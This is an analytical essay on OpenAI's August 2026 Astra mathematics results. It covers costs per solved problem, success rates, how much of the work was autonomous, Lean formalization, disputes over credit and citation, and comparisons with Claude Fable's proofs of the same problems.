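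That estimate is the only cost in the announcement. The average result took the equivalent of "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking", according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. ChatGPT Pro has a flat monthly fee, so three hours of it has no list price. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) converted the three hours to somewhere between 1 and 20 million tokens and between $100 and $1,000, and stressed how rough both ranges are. Astra's average of $200 in August, or $360 to $400 at its own later prices, falls inside the dollar range.

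OpenAI gave the average cost of a *result*, but not of a failed attempt. If a failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, 4,000 attempts at $100 to $1,000 each would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. The top of that range is close to the $10,000 from FrontierMath Erdős, but the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate because the price is uncertain by a factor of ten and the cost of failures is a guess.

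The three hours have at least one known exception, the release's most celebrated result, on the Riemann zeta function. OpenAI obtained it outside its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing power than the rest.

The success rate was 372 out of about 4,000, or 9%. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" and note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45%. Without the list of problems behind each figure, an outsider can't tell whether the lower rate reflects harder problems or a less favourable way of counting.

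### "Progress on" a problem is not a solution

The 9% includes partial results, because OpenAI counted results that either resolve an open problem or make substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 solved problems, or 6% of those attempted. Under the same assumptions as before, the cost per fully solved problem rises to between $1,700 and $17,000.

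OpenAI's result on the zeta function was major progress, but it did not settle the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before been able to exclude a strip of fixed width. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis itself, found with Claude and written in Lean, as Liu recounts.

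Errors found after the announcement can also reduce the number of solutions. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a single sign error broke an argument in one and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised fourteen more within days. Complete Lean certificates protect 42% of the results against such errors, while the rest depend on human or AI reviewers. Liu reports that a checking agent running on Astra found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in all eleven OpenAI preprints in one test. Many mistakes in mathematical papers can be repaired, so the eleven results aren't necessarily false.

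All ten August results had Lean certificates from the start, so their correctness is better supported than that of most results in the October release.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the definition of success matters, because it records both solutions and partial progress. It tested seven models on 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours for each problem. Four AI models then judged every submission as solved, unsolved or partial progress, and graded partial progress as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough. An improved bound or a proof for a meaningful family of cases counted as nontrivial.

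On average, the judges found that Astra had solved 14% of the problems. The success rate is 84% if nontrivial progress and breakthroughs also count. The judges, which were language models, disagreed about what was solved. Two counted nine solutions, one counted 13 and one counted 15. Even the highest count is far below the number of problems with substantial progress.

A count of solved problems can be wrong even when a computer has checked every proof. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements, but these covered only seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants, and only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. Dividing the project's cost by nine instead of four would understate the cost per solved problem by more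 than half.

Counting only the results that settle the question mathematicians had posed changes the August figures less. Six of the ten qualify, all but those on sphere packing, codes, the permanent and the closest vector problem. Dividing $2,000 by six instead of ten gives $333 per settled question at Sol's prices, excluding the cost of the problems Astra failed to solve.

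## What the model did and what people did

Even an exact cost for the August results would not show how much of the mathematics Astra did alone, because a token bill does not record whose ideas went into the prompt. A stage of work is autonomous if no person supplies mathematical ideas or corrections after the initial prompt. In May, OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* presented the unit-distance result as the first time a prominent open problem was "solved autonomously by AI". OpenAI did not call the August results autonomous, and it credited people with a share of the later stages.

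### The problems and the prompts

People at OpenAI almost certainly chose the problems, although the company did not describe how. It said only that it tests its models on open research problems during development. In May it had used a collection of Erdős problems, but the August results come from eight fields and only two of the ten have numbers in the Erdős catalogue, so somebody must have drawn up a broader list. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician whose remarks thezvi reprinted, called the release "a concerted elicitation effort", meaning that OpenAI had deliberately worked to bring out what its model could do.

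Choosing a problem is itself a mathematical contribution. thezvi noticed that the solved problems had a lot of theory around them but had received relatively little attention, and a specialist is well placed to spot such problems. The wording of the prompt matters too. Before August, nobody knew whether every group is sofic. A prompt that asked for a non-sofic group, rather than whether one exists, would have directed all of Astra's effort toward the correct answer.

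The unpublished prompts may contain only the statement of each problem, or they may run to several pages, with relevant papers and a suggested line of attack. A search that started from a prompt with those hints would still count as autonomous under the usual definition. OpenAI has published the prompt for another proof, of the cycle double cover conjecture, as Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported. Levent Alpöge later solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable, using what he called a "generic prompt", which is some indirect evidence that Astra did not need hints.

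### The search and the first verdict

OpenAI was clearest about the search, attributing the mathematical arguments to its system and calling them, in effect, proofs "generated entirely by an AI system". Nobody outside the company can confirm this, but nothing in the public record contradicts it.

Almost as little is known about the harness as about the prompts. According to noze, the Lean repository's metadata list the framework as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those metadata accompany the formal proofs, so they may describe only the formalization. Astra may have searched as one agent or a large group, and OpenAI may have restarted it many times.

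OpenAI then had to decide which arguments were correct, but it did not explain how it did this. It wrote that the model formalized the arguments "afterward", once the manuscripts existed, so there were no Lean proofs to rely on yet. Its mathematicians, other copies of the model, or both may have checked the arguments.

Outside experts seem to have had little part in the Astra results, unlike with the unit-distance proof in May. Yuen (2026) recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the computer scientist Lijie Chen sent the quantum write-up to him and "a couple others" a couple of days before Yuen's post of 2 August. Yuen was busy and had not looked at it when OpenAI published.

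### The manuscripts

OpenAI says "humans with the same model" (Astra) prepared the manuscripts, which could mean anything from careful rewriting to light editing.

There is some evidence that people worked on crediting earlier research. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who objected to OpenAI's publicity, told Scientific American that the company's mathematicians did their best to attribute earlier ideas correctly in the paper. According to noze, the repository also records that OpenAI contacted the people behind the two earlier sphere-packing projects in Lean.

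The exposition, at least in the quantum chapter, looks much more like the model's. Yuen saw in it the habits of "a lot of ChatGPT-generated proofs" and wished that OpenAI had "spent a couple more prompts" cleaning it up. According to thezvi, Glazer agreed with Yuen that Astra and Sol are poor at identifying which parts of a proof are hard when they explain it to people.

### What the quantum write-up explains

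An outline of the proof helps explain Yuen's complaint. Two entangled players play $n$ copies of a game, and their best chance of winning a single copy is $1-\varepsilon$. The proof has to show that even after winning some of the copies, they are still likely enough to lose one of the others. Otherwise, before playing a single copy, they could prepare the quantum state that those wins leave behind, then insert the referee's real questions and win with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$, which is impossible.

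This is hard because each player sees only one of the two questions and must adjust half of a shared state without communicating with the other. Uhlmann's theorem helps because, if two shared states look nearly the same from one player's side, it supplies an operation on the other side that approximately turns one state into the other. Yuen identified the technical crux of OpenAI's proof as the particular Uhlmann transformation that aligns all the states. This transformation appears only in the fourth section of the write-up.

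The manuscript contains the theorem and the calculations, which Yuen thought he might check in an afternoon. But he could not find out why anyone would have tried this approach, what wider theory it belongs to, or what else it could prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT these questions and came away frustrated.

By October, another mathematician had given reasons of this kind for a different proof of the theorem. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, begins with the methods that fail. The proof must measure how far each player's half of the shared state depends on the other player's question, and the measure from the classical, non-quantum proof misses some of this dependence. In one of Jain's examples, a sign in the shared state flips only when both questions are 1. Each half on its own looks like pure noise whatever the questions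 are, so the measure is zero. But players who could prepare that state without talking would win the CHSH game, a well-known test, every time, and quantum mechanics limits their chance of winning to about 85%.

An older quantum measure detects the flipped sign, but it can overcount. If the referee's two questions are correlated, it registers a full bit of dependence even when the players have nothing to prepare. Jain therefore compares the state with one that keeps the referee's original correlation, so that only the remaining dependence counts.

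This answers Yuen's "why" for Jain's route but not for OpenAI's. The new work has also strengthened the theorem. In OpenAI's bound, the exponent shrinks like $\varepsilon^{13}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Song later improved this to $\varepsilon^3$, and Jain obtained the same power. For a game that the players lose at least 10% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so $\varepsilon^{13}$ is $10^{-13}$ and $\varepsilon^3$ is $10^{-3}$. Other constants aside, the newer bounds need ten billion times fewer repetitions to guarantee the same drop in the chance of winning them all.

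### "How the Ideas Came Together"

OpenAI published *How the Ideas Came Together*, a 62-page narration meant to explain where the ideas came from. A model reconstructed the narration from its unpublished reasoning, with about six pages for each result.

Yuen found the quantum part "interesting but opaque". It states the problem and then makes what he called "a leap of intuition" to the resolvent, a standard tool of operator theory that in its simplest form is the inverse $(A - z)^{-1}$ of a shifted matrix. Some exotic entropy calculations then show that the idea works. The narration doesn't explain the leap, which is the step that matters most to a reader who wants to know how Astra found the proof.

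A reconstruction is weak evidence of how the work was done in any case. A model that summarizes a long search can leave out the dead ends, and it may also omit a message that a researcher sent halfway through. Readers cannot compare the summary with the original. Human mathematicians also publish polished proofs without their notes, but readers do not usually rely on those papers to learn who took part in the work.

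OpenAI also published the prompts for ten of the October results. This was an improvement on August, because the prompts show what people told the model at the start. But Leech and colleagues objected that the company called its compressed summaries of the model's attempts "reasoning traces".

### Who wrote the Lean proofs

OpenAI's announcement describes the formalization twice. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that, after the manuscripts, "the model formalized each argument in a Lean certificate". Further down, in a passage about attribution, it wrote, "We helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean".

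Readers have drawn different conclusions from the two sentences. Sienicki and Sienicki credit the model with the formalization, while *OpenAI，在制造“数学基础危机”吗* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, credits people. The sentences are compatible if Astra wrote most or all of the code and people assisted, but it is unclear what people assisted with. The stage would still be autonomous if they only installed software and restarted a stalled run, but not if they chose the Lean definitions or broke a difficult proof into lemmas.

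The answer does not affect the proofs' validity, but it matters a great deal for an estimate of what Astra can do unaided.

People are most needed to check that the Lean theorems mean what mathematicians intended. The repository's "agent-reviewed" label shows only that AI agents did some reviewing, and OpenAI has not said that any person compared the twelve main statements with the manuscripts before publication. Agents may be good at this check, but if Astra misinterpreted a definition when it wrote the Lean code, a second copy could easily make the same mistake.

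Human reviewers took up the comparison afterwards. For their project, Sienicki and Sienicki asked reviewers to distinguish between the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. One reviewer of the non-sofic chapter stressed that the conventions in results borrowed from other papers have to match. The project accepted reports written with AI assistance, and Sienicki and Sienicki also used generative AI in preparing their article.

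OpenAI made the final choice of which results to publish and gave no criteria. If it left out results that had needed a lot of human steering, the published ten would make Astra look more autonomous than it usually was.

### OpenAI's position on authorship

OpenAI argued that people who signed a proof that a machine had devised would give a false picture of what the machine did and of "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". The manuscript's abstract attributes the work to "an internal OpenAI model", according to noze. The company put its own name on the paper and accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

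This conflicts with the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a statement of principles from June 2026 that the International Mathematical Union endorses. According to 虎嗅网, 3,423 people had signed it by 4 August. The declaration reserves authorship for people. Its signatories hold that human authors are wholly responsible for a paper's correctness and for citing earlier work fully and accurately. They also warn that AI can hide the collective human labour behind a result.

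OpenAI's argument is good on the question of credit, because a mathematician who signs a proof that a machine devised misleads readers about who had the idea. But readers also use authorship to see who must answer for mistakes, and a company's name doesn't identify a particular person. In its announcement, OpenAI accepted responsibility only for correctness, which the Lean certificates already protected better than anything else in the release. Citations had no such protection, and mathematicians soon complained about them. An OpenAI spokesperson then made a broader commitment, telling Scientific American that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians".

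The argument also assumes that people did not contribute ideas along the way. Crediting the system with a whole proof is honest only if that is true, and the evidence for it is in the unpublished prompts and reasoning.

### More and less human help in other 2026 work

In February, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians released ten problems from their own research and withheld the answers. The rules barred people from helping the models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

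OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that researchers ran successive versions of a model, which was still in training, with "limited human supervision". They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they used their own judgment to pick the best of several attempts.

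A person who suggests which strategy to retry is making a mathematical contribution, even if the model invented the strategy, because they are judging which one is promising. Those searches were therefore not autonomous by the strict definition. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. The Stack reported that the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts, and that OpenAI later devised a method that runs without human intervention but had tried it on only one of the proofs.

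First Proof also shows that the people judging the output can be wrong. OpenAI at first believed its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but withdrew that opinion after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

OpenAI used the phrase "limited human supervision" for a process with at least four kinds of human involvement, so a general phrase about who generated the arguments does not rule out similar help with the August problems. However, there is no evidence that OpenAI handled those problems in the same way.

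Other projects divided the work differently. Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Sothanaphan then translated it into ordinary mathematical prose, according to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). In a physics paper on the scattering of gluons, the particles that bind quarks, people worked out the first formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them in a special case and guessed a general formula, according to 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026). An internal OpenAI model then proved the guess. Readers know who found each formula in that paper, but they know less about who did what in the August results. The prompts are unpublished in both cases, though one of the physics paper's authors posted a transcript of the chat behind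 a follow-up paper.

Alpöge described his runs of Claude Fable on the August problems more specifically than OpenAI described its searches. He wrote, in a post that thezvi reprinted, that the runs were "totally autonomous" and that the model had no internet access. But Alpöge did not have to find problems the model could solve, because OpenAI had just published ten.

### Where the word "autonomous" fits

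Judging by OpenAI's account, "autonomous" best describes the search in the August work. It probably also describes most of the Lean coding, though people "helped" in some unstated way. People were involved in choosing the problems, preparing the manuscripts and selecting the ten results, so those steps were not autonomous. It is unclear whether a person or a model first judged the arguments. The agents may have checked the Lean statements alone, but that is the step mathematicians would most like a person to have checked.

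*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) rates whole projects from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. A system at level 1 performs one bounded task. At level 2 it connects several tasks but still depends substantially on people to make selections, transfer information or give approval. At level 5 it identifies important problems by itself. The August project comes closest to level 2, because Astra searched, formalized and helped with the writing, while people decided what it worked on and what to make public. The levels do not measure scientific merit. Even at about level 2, the project disproved a conjecture that had stood since 1980.

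## Earlier papers and other models that reached the same results

Astra found its non-sofic group using perhaps a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. Critics soon offered two explanations for how it could solve old problems for so little money. One was that people had already published most of the ideas the proofs needed. The other was that models already on sale could have solved the same problems if anyone had asked them to.

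### What the non-sofic proof took from earlier work

Specialists analyzed this proof within days, so the earlier work it relies on is well documented. The card shuffles that imitate a sofic group can be drawn as a finite network, with a point for each card and links to the places where a few basic shuffles send it. In 2016 the mathematician Gábor Kun proved that, for groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a strong kind of rigidity, such a network splits into expanders after negligible changes. Expanders are networks so well connected that splitting one into two large parts requires cutting many links.

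In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, studied approximations that consist of a single expander. They showed that any group commuting with the rigid one must then be locally embeddable into finite groups (LEF). This means that finite groups can reproduce every finite piece of the group's multiplication table exactly, whereas soficity requires only an approximate copy.

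Kun's theorem yields many expanders, but the joint 2019 theorem needs a single one, so the two could not be combined directly. According to Kun's employer, the Rényi Institute (2026), Astra found a way to match the separate expanders and extract one to which the 2019 theorem applied.

Fournier-Facio states the resulting criterion for two infinite groups $\Gamma \leq G$, both with property (T), where $\Gamma$ and finitely many elements $t_i$ generate $G$, and $t_i \Gamma t_i^{-1}$ lies inside $\Gamma$ for each $i$. The criterion applies to a finitely generated subgroup $J$ of $G$ that commutes with $\Gamma$ and shares only the identity with it, provided that $t_1 J t_1^{-1}$ lies inside $\Gamma$. If $G$ is sofic, $J$ is LEF. Astra took $J$ to be Thompson's group $V$, which is known not to be LEF, so $G$ cannot be sofic.

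Astra still needed a suitable $G$. Groups that resemble Thompson's almost never have property (T), but a theorem that Ershov and Jaikin-Zapirain published in 2010 shows that groups of matrices over the binary Leavitt algebra do. These matrix groups also act on the same strings of zeros and ones as $V$. Birget and Nekrashevych had independently noticed this connection to $V$ in 2004.

Thom called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary" on the website MathOverflow, Scientific American reported. Fournier-Facio finds the statement of the criterion more creative than its proof. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the criterion, he writes, but might never have thought of stating it. There are countless possible stronger versions of the 2019 theorem, many of them surely false and many others perhaps true but useless. A mathematician has to guess which one deserves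 months of work, while a model can "throw things at the wall and see what sticks".

This is the most convincing explanation of the low price. A few million tokens are enough to try many statements if the theorems they build on already exist. But published ideas don't fully explain it, because the 2019 theorem had been available to everyone for seven years. Some experts were also working on related problems. Thom and a colleague, Alekseev, had been circulating a related rigidity theorem for several weeks before the announcement. Kun and Thom then combined that theorem with Astra's criterion to build another family of non-sofic groups, in a paper that appeared on 7 August.

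The quantum proof also builds on earlier work, extending Yuen's 2016 paper. It overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that Yuen thought were "probably known, in some collective fashion, to operator theorists and functional analysts". Few people work in all of these fields, but a language model is trained on papers from each.

### Miller's complaint about the sphere-packing proof

The sphere-packing result also extends an established method, the linear program of Gorbachev, Cohn and Elkies. One looks for a function $f$ on $n$-dimensional space that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform $\hat f$ is never negative. Any such function limits the density $\Delta$ of a packing:

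$$\Delta \leq \frac{v_n}{2^n}\cdot\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)},$$

where $v_n$ is the volume of the unit ball. The smaller the ratio $f(0)/\hat f(0)$, the better the bound.

OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, the model-written narration, describes how to turn this into a question about how small a ball can be. It rescales $f$ to a function $h$ that agrees with its own Fourier transform at the origin, and sets $g = \hat h - h$. This $g$ changes sign under the Fourier transform and is never negative outside a ball of radius $R = (f(0)/\hat f(0))^{1/n}$. Since $g$ integrates to zero, half of its total mass is negative, and all of that half must lie inside the ball. An early approach showed only that $R$ must be at least about $0.28\sqrt n$. The final proof raises this bound to $\sqrt n/\pi$, about $0.32\sqrt n$, and constructs functions that come arbitrarily close to that radius. Putting $\sqrt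 n/\pi$ into the inequality gives a density of roughly $(e/2\pi)^{n/2}$, which is the $2^{-0.6044n}$ that OpenAI announced.

The narration credits the linear program to its inventors and attaches references to the step with $g$. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the manuscript's proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented that argument as its own. The article does not identify the argument. Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and said that the pattern "points to research misconduct".

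Some evidence suggests that this is a pattern. In May, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that for OpenAI's unit-distance proof, too, there were "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". She added in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that a human who knew of those results and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice". OpenAI therefore had about ten weeks' warning before August.

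The charge that OpenAI did this deliberately is harder to support. A model can reproduce an argument from its training without any sign of its source, and the people preparing the manuscript may not recognize it. Human authors miss sources too. Fournier-Facio posted the first version of his note on the evening of 1 August, and two colleagues then told him about missing citations. In October, Sandhu and Thom (2026), in *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, reworked a construction based on another OpenAI manuscript. They thanked Ian Agol for pointing out that earlier work by Dvir bears on the crucial interpolation step. Mathematicians usually catch such omissions by showing drafts to colleagues. OpenAI left little time for this, since Fournier-Facio saw an early version of the non-sofic chapter only on 31 July.

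### The claim of a decade without progress

OpenAI's page of 1 August described all ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". OpenAI removed this claim on 3 August, according to Fournier-Facio. When Scientific American covered the dispute later that week, it quoted the phrase "long-standing open problem", which can also describe a problem that has seen recent progress.

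The 2016 papers by Kun and Yuen are close to the ten-year cutoff, and the one by Kun and Thom is well within it. Astra's proofs start from these papers, so it would have been a weak defence for OpenAI to argue that none of them settled the main question.

Scientific American wrote that both results use recent ideas "without properly citing them", which seems too harsh on the non-sofic chapter. Two days before OpenAI revised the manuscript, the Rényi Institute reported that the manuscript explicitly named Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as the two main inputs to this part of the proof. Fournier-Facio objected mainly to the announcement and blamed "the big PR machine" rather than OpenAI's mathematicians, whereas Miller objected to the mathematics paper itself.

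OpenAI told the magazine that it planned "small updates" to the paper that week, "consistent with standard academic practice". MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists a revision dated 6 August.

Astra reused old ideas, but neither Miller nor Fournier-Facio claimed that an earlier paper already contained the result itself. Earlier papers did contain the results of some other AI proofs. On Christmas morning 2025, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. Within hours, another user of the Erdős website found that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Google DeepMind also found forgotten solutions to nine of the 700 open Erdős problems it went through.

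### Thom's private ChatGPT sessions

Thom and a Dresden colleague had spent months using ChatGPT for unpublished work on extensions of the 2019 theorem and on the problem of matching expanders, the step that Astra contributed. Shortly after the announcement, Thom emailed the OpenAI researchers Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck to ask whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. Sellke replied in one line that this did not happen, according to posts by Thom that Notebookcheck covered in *Plainly dishonest* (2026).

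Thom came to see the answer as dishonest because he thought it addressed only direct access. In September OpenAI faced similar questions about its Navier–Stokes proof. It said that no specific user data had been accessed, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from product use had helped improve its models. Thom objected that removing a name from a chat does not remove the mathematical idea, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that summarized a report by The Verge.

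Thom does not claim to have proof. On 29 June he switched off the setting that allows OpenAI to train on his chats, but the change does not cover earlier conversations. Astra's route also surprised him, because most researchers favoured methods from quantum games. But the papers of 2016 and 2019 were public, and a model could have found the same route from them without any of his chats. Only OpenAI has the records that could settle the matter.

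### Claude Fable's five proofs

The evidence for the second explanation came from Levent Alpöge. He works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and at Harvard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In July he had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. After OpenAI's announcement he gave Fable the ten August problems, and 24 hours later he reported that it had solved half of them.

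The five were Connes's rigidity conjecture, the circuit bounds for the permanent, quantum parallel repetition, the closest vector problem and Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Alpöge ran the model with a generic prompt and no internet access, and described "paranoia to ensure no information leaked". Fable found essentially the same argument as Astra only for Ehrhart's conjecture. Alpöge promised to post the proofs as PDFs. His posts, which thezvi reprinted, don't include the cost or the number of attempts.

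The differences between Fable's arguments and OpenAI's make it unlikely that Fable had access to OpenAI's proofs. They also suggest that at least four of these problems can be solved in more than one way. A problem with several workable solutions is easier for any search to solve.

There were also reports that Sol and Fable had each proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. That would bring the number of August problems solved by another model to six. These reports are weaker evidence than Alpöge's, because OpenAI's proof was already public and a chatbot with web search could have looked it up.

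Fable was on sale before August. If Alpöge's five proofs are correct, a customer who asked the right questions could have obtained several of these results without waiting for Astra. But the proofs don't show that $2,000 would have been enough. Alpöge may have used far more computing power than OpenAI did, and an Anthropic employee doesn't necessarily pay list prices.

### The missing control group

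Marcus concluded that Astra might be only an incremental advance. He thought OpenAI's real discovery may have been which open problems can be solved by a certain kind of search, and that a person probably had the idea of running that search. He also complained, in a post that thezvi reprinted, that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group". As a control, OpenAI could have given an older model such as Sol the same problems and the same budget before announcing anything. Marcus also noted a report that OpenAI had not decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or GPT-5.7, but a product's name is a marketing decision and is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

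The mathematician Elliot Glazer likewise suspected that Astra was not "a step change beyond Sol", and thought Sol could have reached some of the ten results.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, agreed that OpenAI should have run a control, and suspected it had skipped one because the result would have been worse marketing. But he did not accept that Fable's success made Astra ordinary. He compared the case to computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos could find exploitable flaws without being told where to look, and weaker models could often find a flaw too once people knew which piece of code contained it. Astra's successes came from a larger set of problems, most of which might have been hopeless, while Alpöge started from a list on which every problem had a known solution. Mowshowitz did not think outsiders had enough information to say whether Astra was a step change.

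The score of ten to five in Astra's favor is not a fair comparison, because OpenAI selected problems that Astra had solved. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving any of 20 problems in one attempt. The first solves about ten, and its maker publishes those. The second, given only the published ten, solves about five. Astra itself might not solve all ten again, since it proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts.

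The comparison could also overstate Fable's ability if Alpöge made many attempts at each problem. Nobody has published Fable's results on the problems that Astra failed to solve, and Fable might have solved some of those. A fair test would give both models the whole original list and equal budgets. The closest public test is Epoch AI's comparison, which used a list fixed in advance and in which only Astra solved any problems. This favours Mowshowitz's reading, though the models differ by only a few solved problems.

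Alpöge's experiment cannot show how Fable would do on an unsorted list of problems, because it used a list that OpenAI had already paid to sort. Success on an unsorted list matters more than success on a sorted one when estimating the cost of research.

### How the news could have helped

Alpöge's precautions could keep OpenAI's proofs away from Fable, but a problem's wording can still reveal which answer is right or how strong a result is achievable. For example, asking for a proof that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate within some fixed power of $n$ sets a target that OpenAI had just shown to be reachable, while asking for any improvement on the best known result does not. Alpöge did not say how he had phrased the ten problems.

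Prompts that make a problem seem solvable may help a model solve it. In December 2025, Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem's answer was unknown. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they got better results by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude reached a result on the Riemann zeta function only after "some encouraging prompts", and suggested that the model had learned from its training data to expect failure on open problems.

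News of a solution also affects the person running the model. Someone who knows that a proof exists has a good reason to restart a stalled search and to distrust a model that gives up. The size of this effect on Fable's five proofs is unknown. An experimenter could measure this effect by mixing newly solved problems with unsolved ones and hiding which are which from both the model and the person running it.

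About a month before the announcement, Yuen had set GPT-5.5 to work on one of the five problems, quantum parallel repetition, and it "didn't make very much progress". GPT-5.5 is older than Sol, and Yuen did not say how long he let it run, so its failure may have had nothing to do with whether anyone knew that a proof existed.

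## How long the work took

The one-week figure for Astra's searches comes only from the "wall time" entry that noze found in the Lean repository's metadata. OpenAI has not explained what the entry measures, and no reliable source shows that the searches took a week. Neither The Decoder nor thezvi reported a duration.

### What "about a week" could mean

Wall time is a programmer's term for the time elapsed from start to finish, including nights and pauses. The entry accompanies the Lean code, so it most likely covers the formalization, or the whole project up to the last Lean file. It could cover the searches alone, but a repository of formal proofs would be an odd place to record their duration.

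The known dates don't show whether the week covered the whole project or only the formalization. Yuen and Fournier-Facio had each received a draft chapter by about 31 July. If the whole project took a week and ended with publication, OpenAI started around 25 July and had drafted at least two chapters about six days later. If only the formalization took a week, OpenAI probably had the arguments by about 25 July and could have run the searches at any time before that.

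The figure is easy to confuse with the week OpenAI spent on First Proof, a February challenge in which it also ran an unreleased model on ten research problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called that effort a "chaotic side-sprint executed in a week" (Anthropic, 2026). The organizers had also set a one-week limit (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI was still training the model during that week, so the week doesn't measure how long one fixed model needed. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the model solved the sixth problem, then solved the fourth two days later, after some more training.

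OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem also took about a week. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the work began on 1 September and OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, but it used a model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". In the spring, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had said that a model could simulate "days to a week" of research-level thinking, according to Tokenfeed's *Math is the road to AGI*. noze attributes its figure to the August repository, so the figure is probably not a garbled version of any of these. But a reader who vaguely remembers that OpenAI solved ten problems in a week may well be thinking of February.

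### Elapsed time, working time and human time

A project can span days but involve only hours of work. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, the researcher Ernest Ryu describes a problem that took 12 hours of work over three days. According to Scientific American, the researcher Ragavan ran GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of Sol that coordinates several agents, in two-hour sessions, redirecting it between sessions. The time Ragavan spent reading drafts between sessions counts toward the elapsed time but not the model's working time.

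When many agents run at once, their total working time can exceed the elapsed time. Ten agents running in parallel for an hour do ten agent-hours of work. A week of elapsed time could include a few hours of computing or thousands.

How long a person would have needed is harder to estimate, because the age of a conjecture can greatly overstate the work people have put into it. Yuen spent a couple of years of graduate school on quantum parallel repetition and proved the weaker 2016 theorem. The stronger version stayed open for another ten years, but he did not work on it that whole time. He "always intended to come back to it". A mathematician whose post thezvi reprinted joked that an AI result in one's own field usually means beating "dan", the only person who had seriously tried the problem in the last decade. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may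 spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

There are rough estimates for First Proof. Harvey reports that each problem had taken its authors weeks to months. OpenAI thought an academic department with the right expertise could conceivably solve many of the ten in one week, which would amount to many weeks of human work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the August problems.

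### Estimating the running time

The search cost gives a rough idea of how long Astra was running. The $2,000 corresponds to at most about 6.7 million output tokens per problem. Suppose one agent writes them in a single stream at 100 tokens a second:

$$\frac{6{,}700{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{100 \text{ tokens per second}} = 67{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 19 \text{ hours}.$$

The speed of 100 tokens a second is an assumption. OpenAI gives no speed in tokens per second on its release page for Astra, and says only that a Fast mode is up to twice as fast as the standard service, at twice the price.

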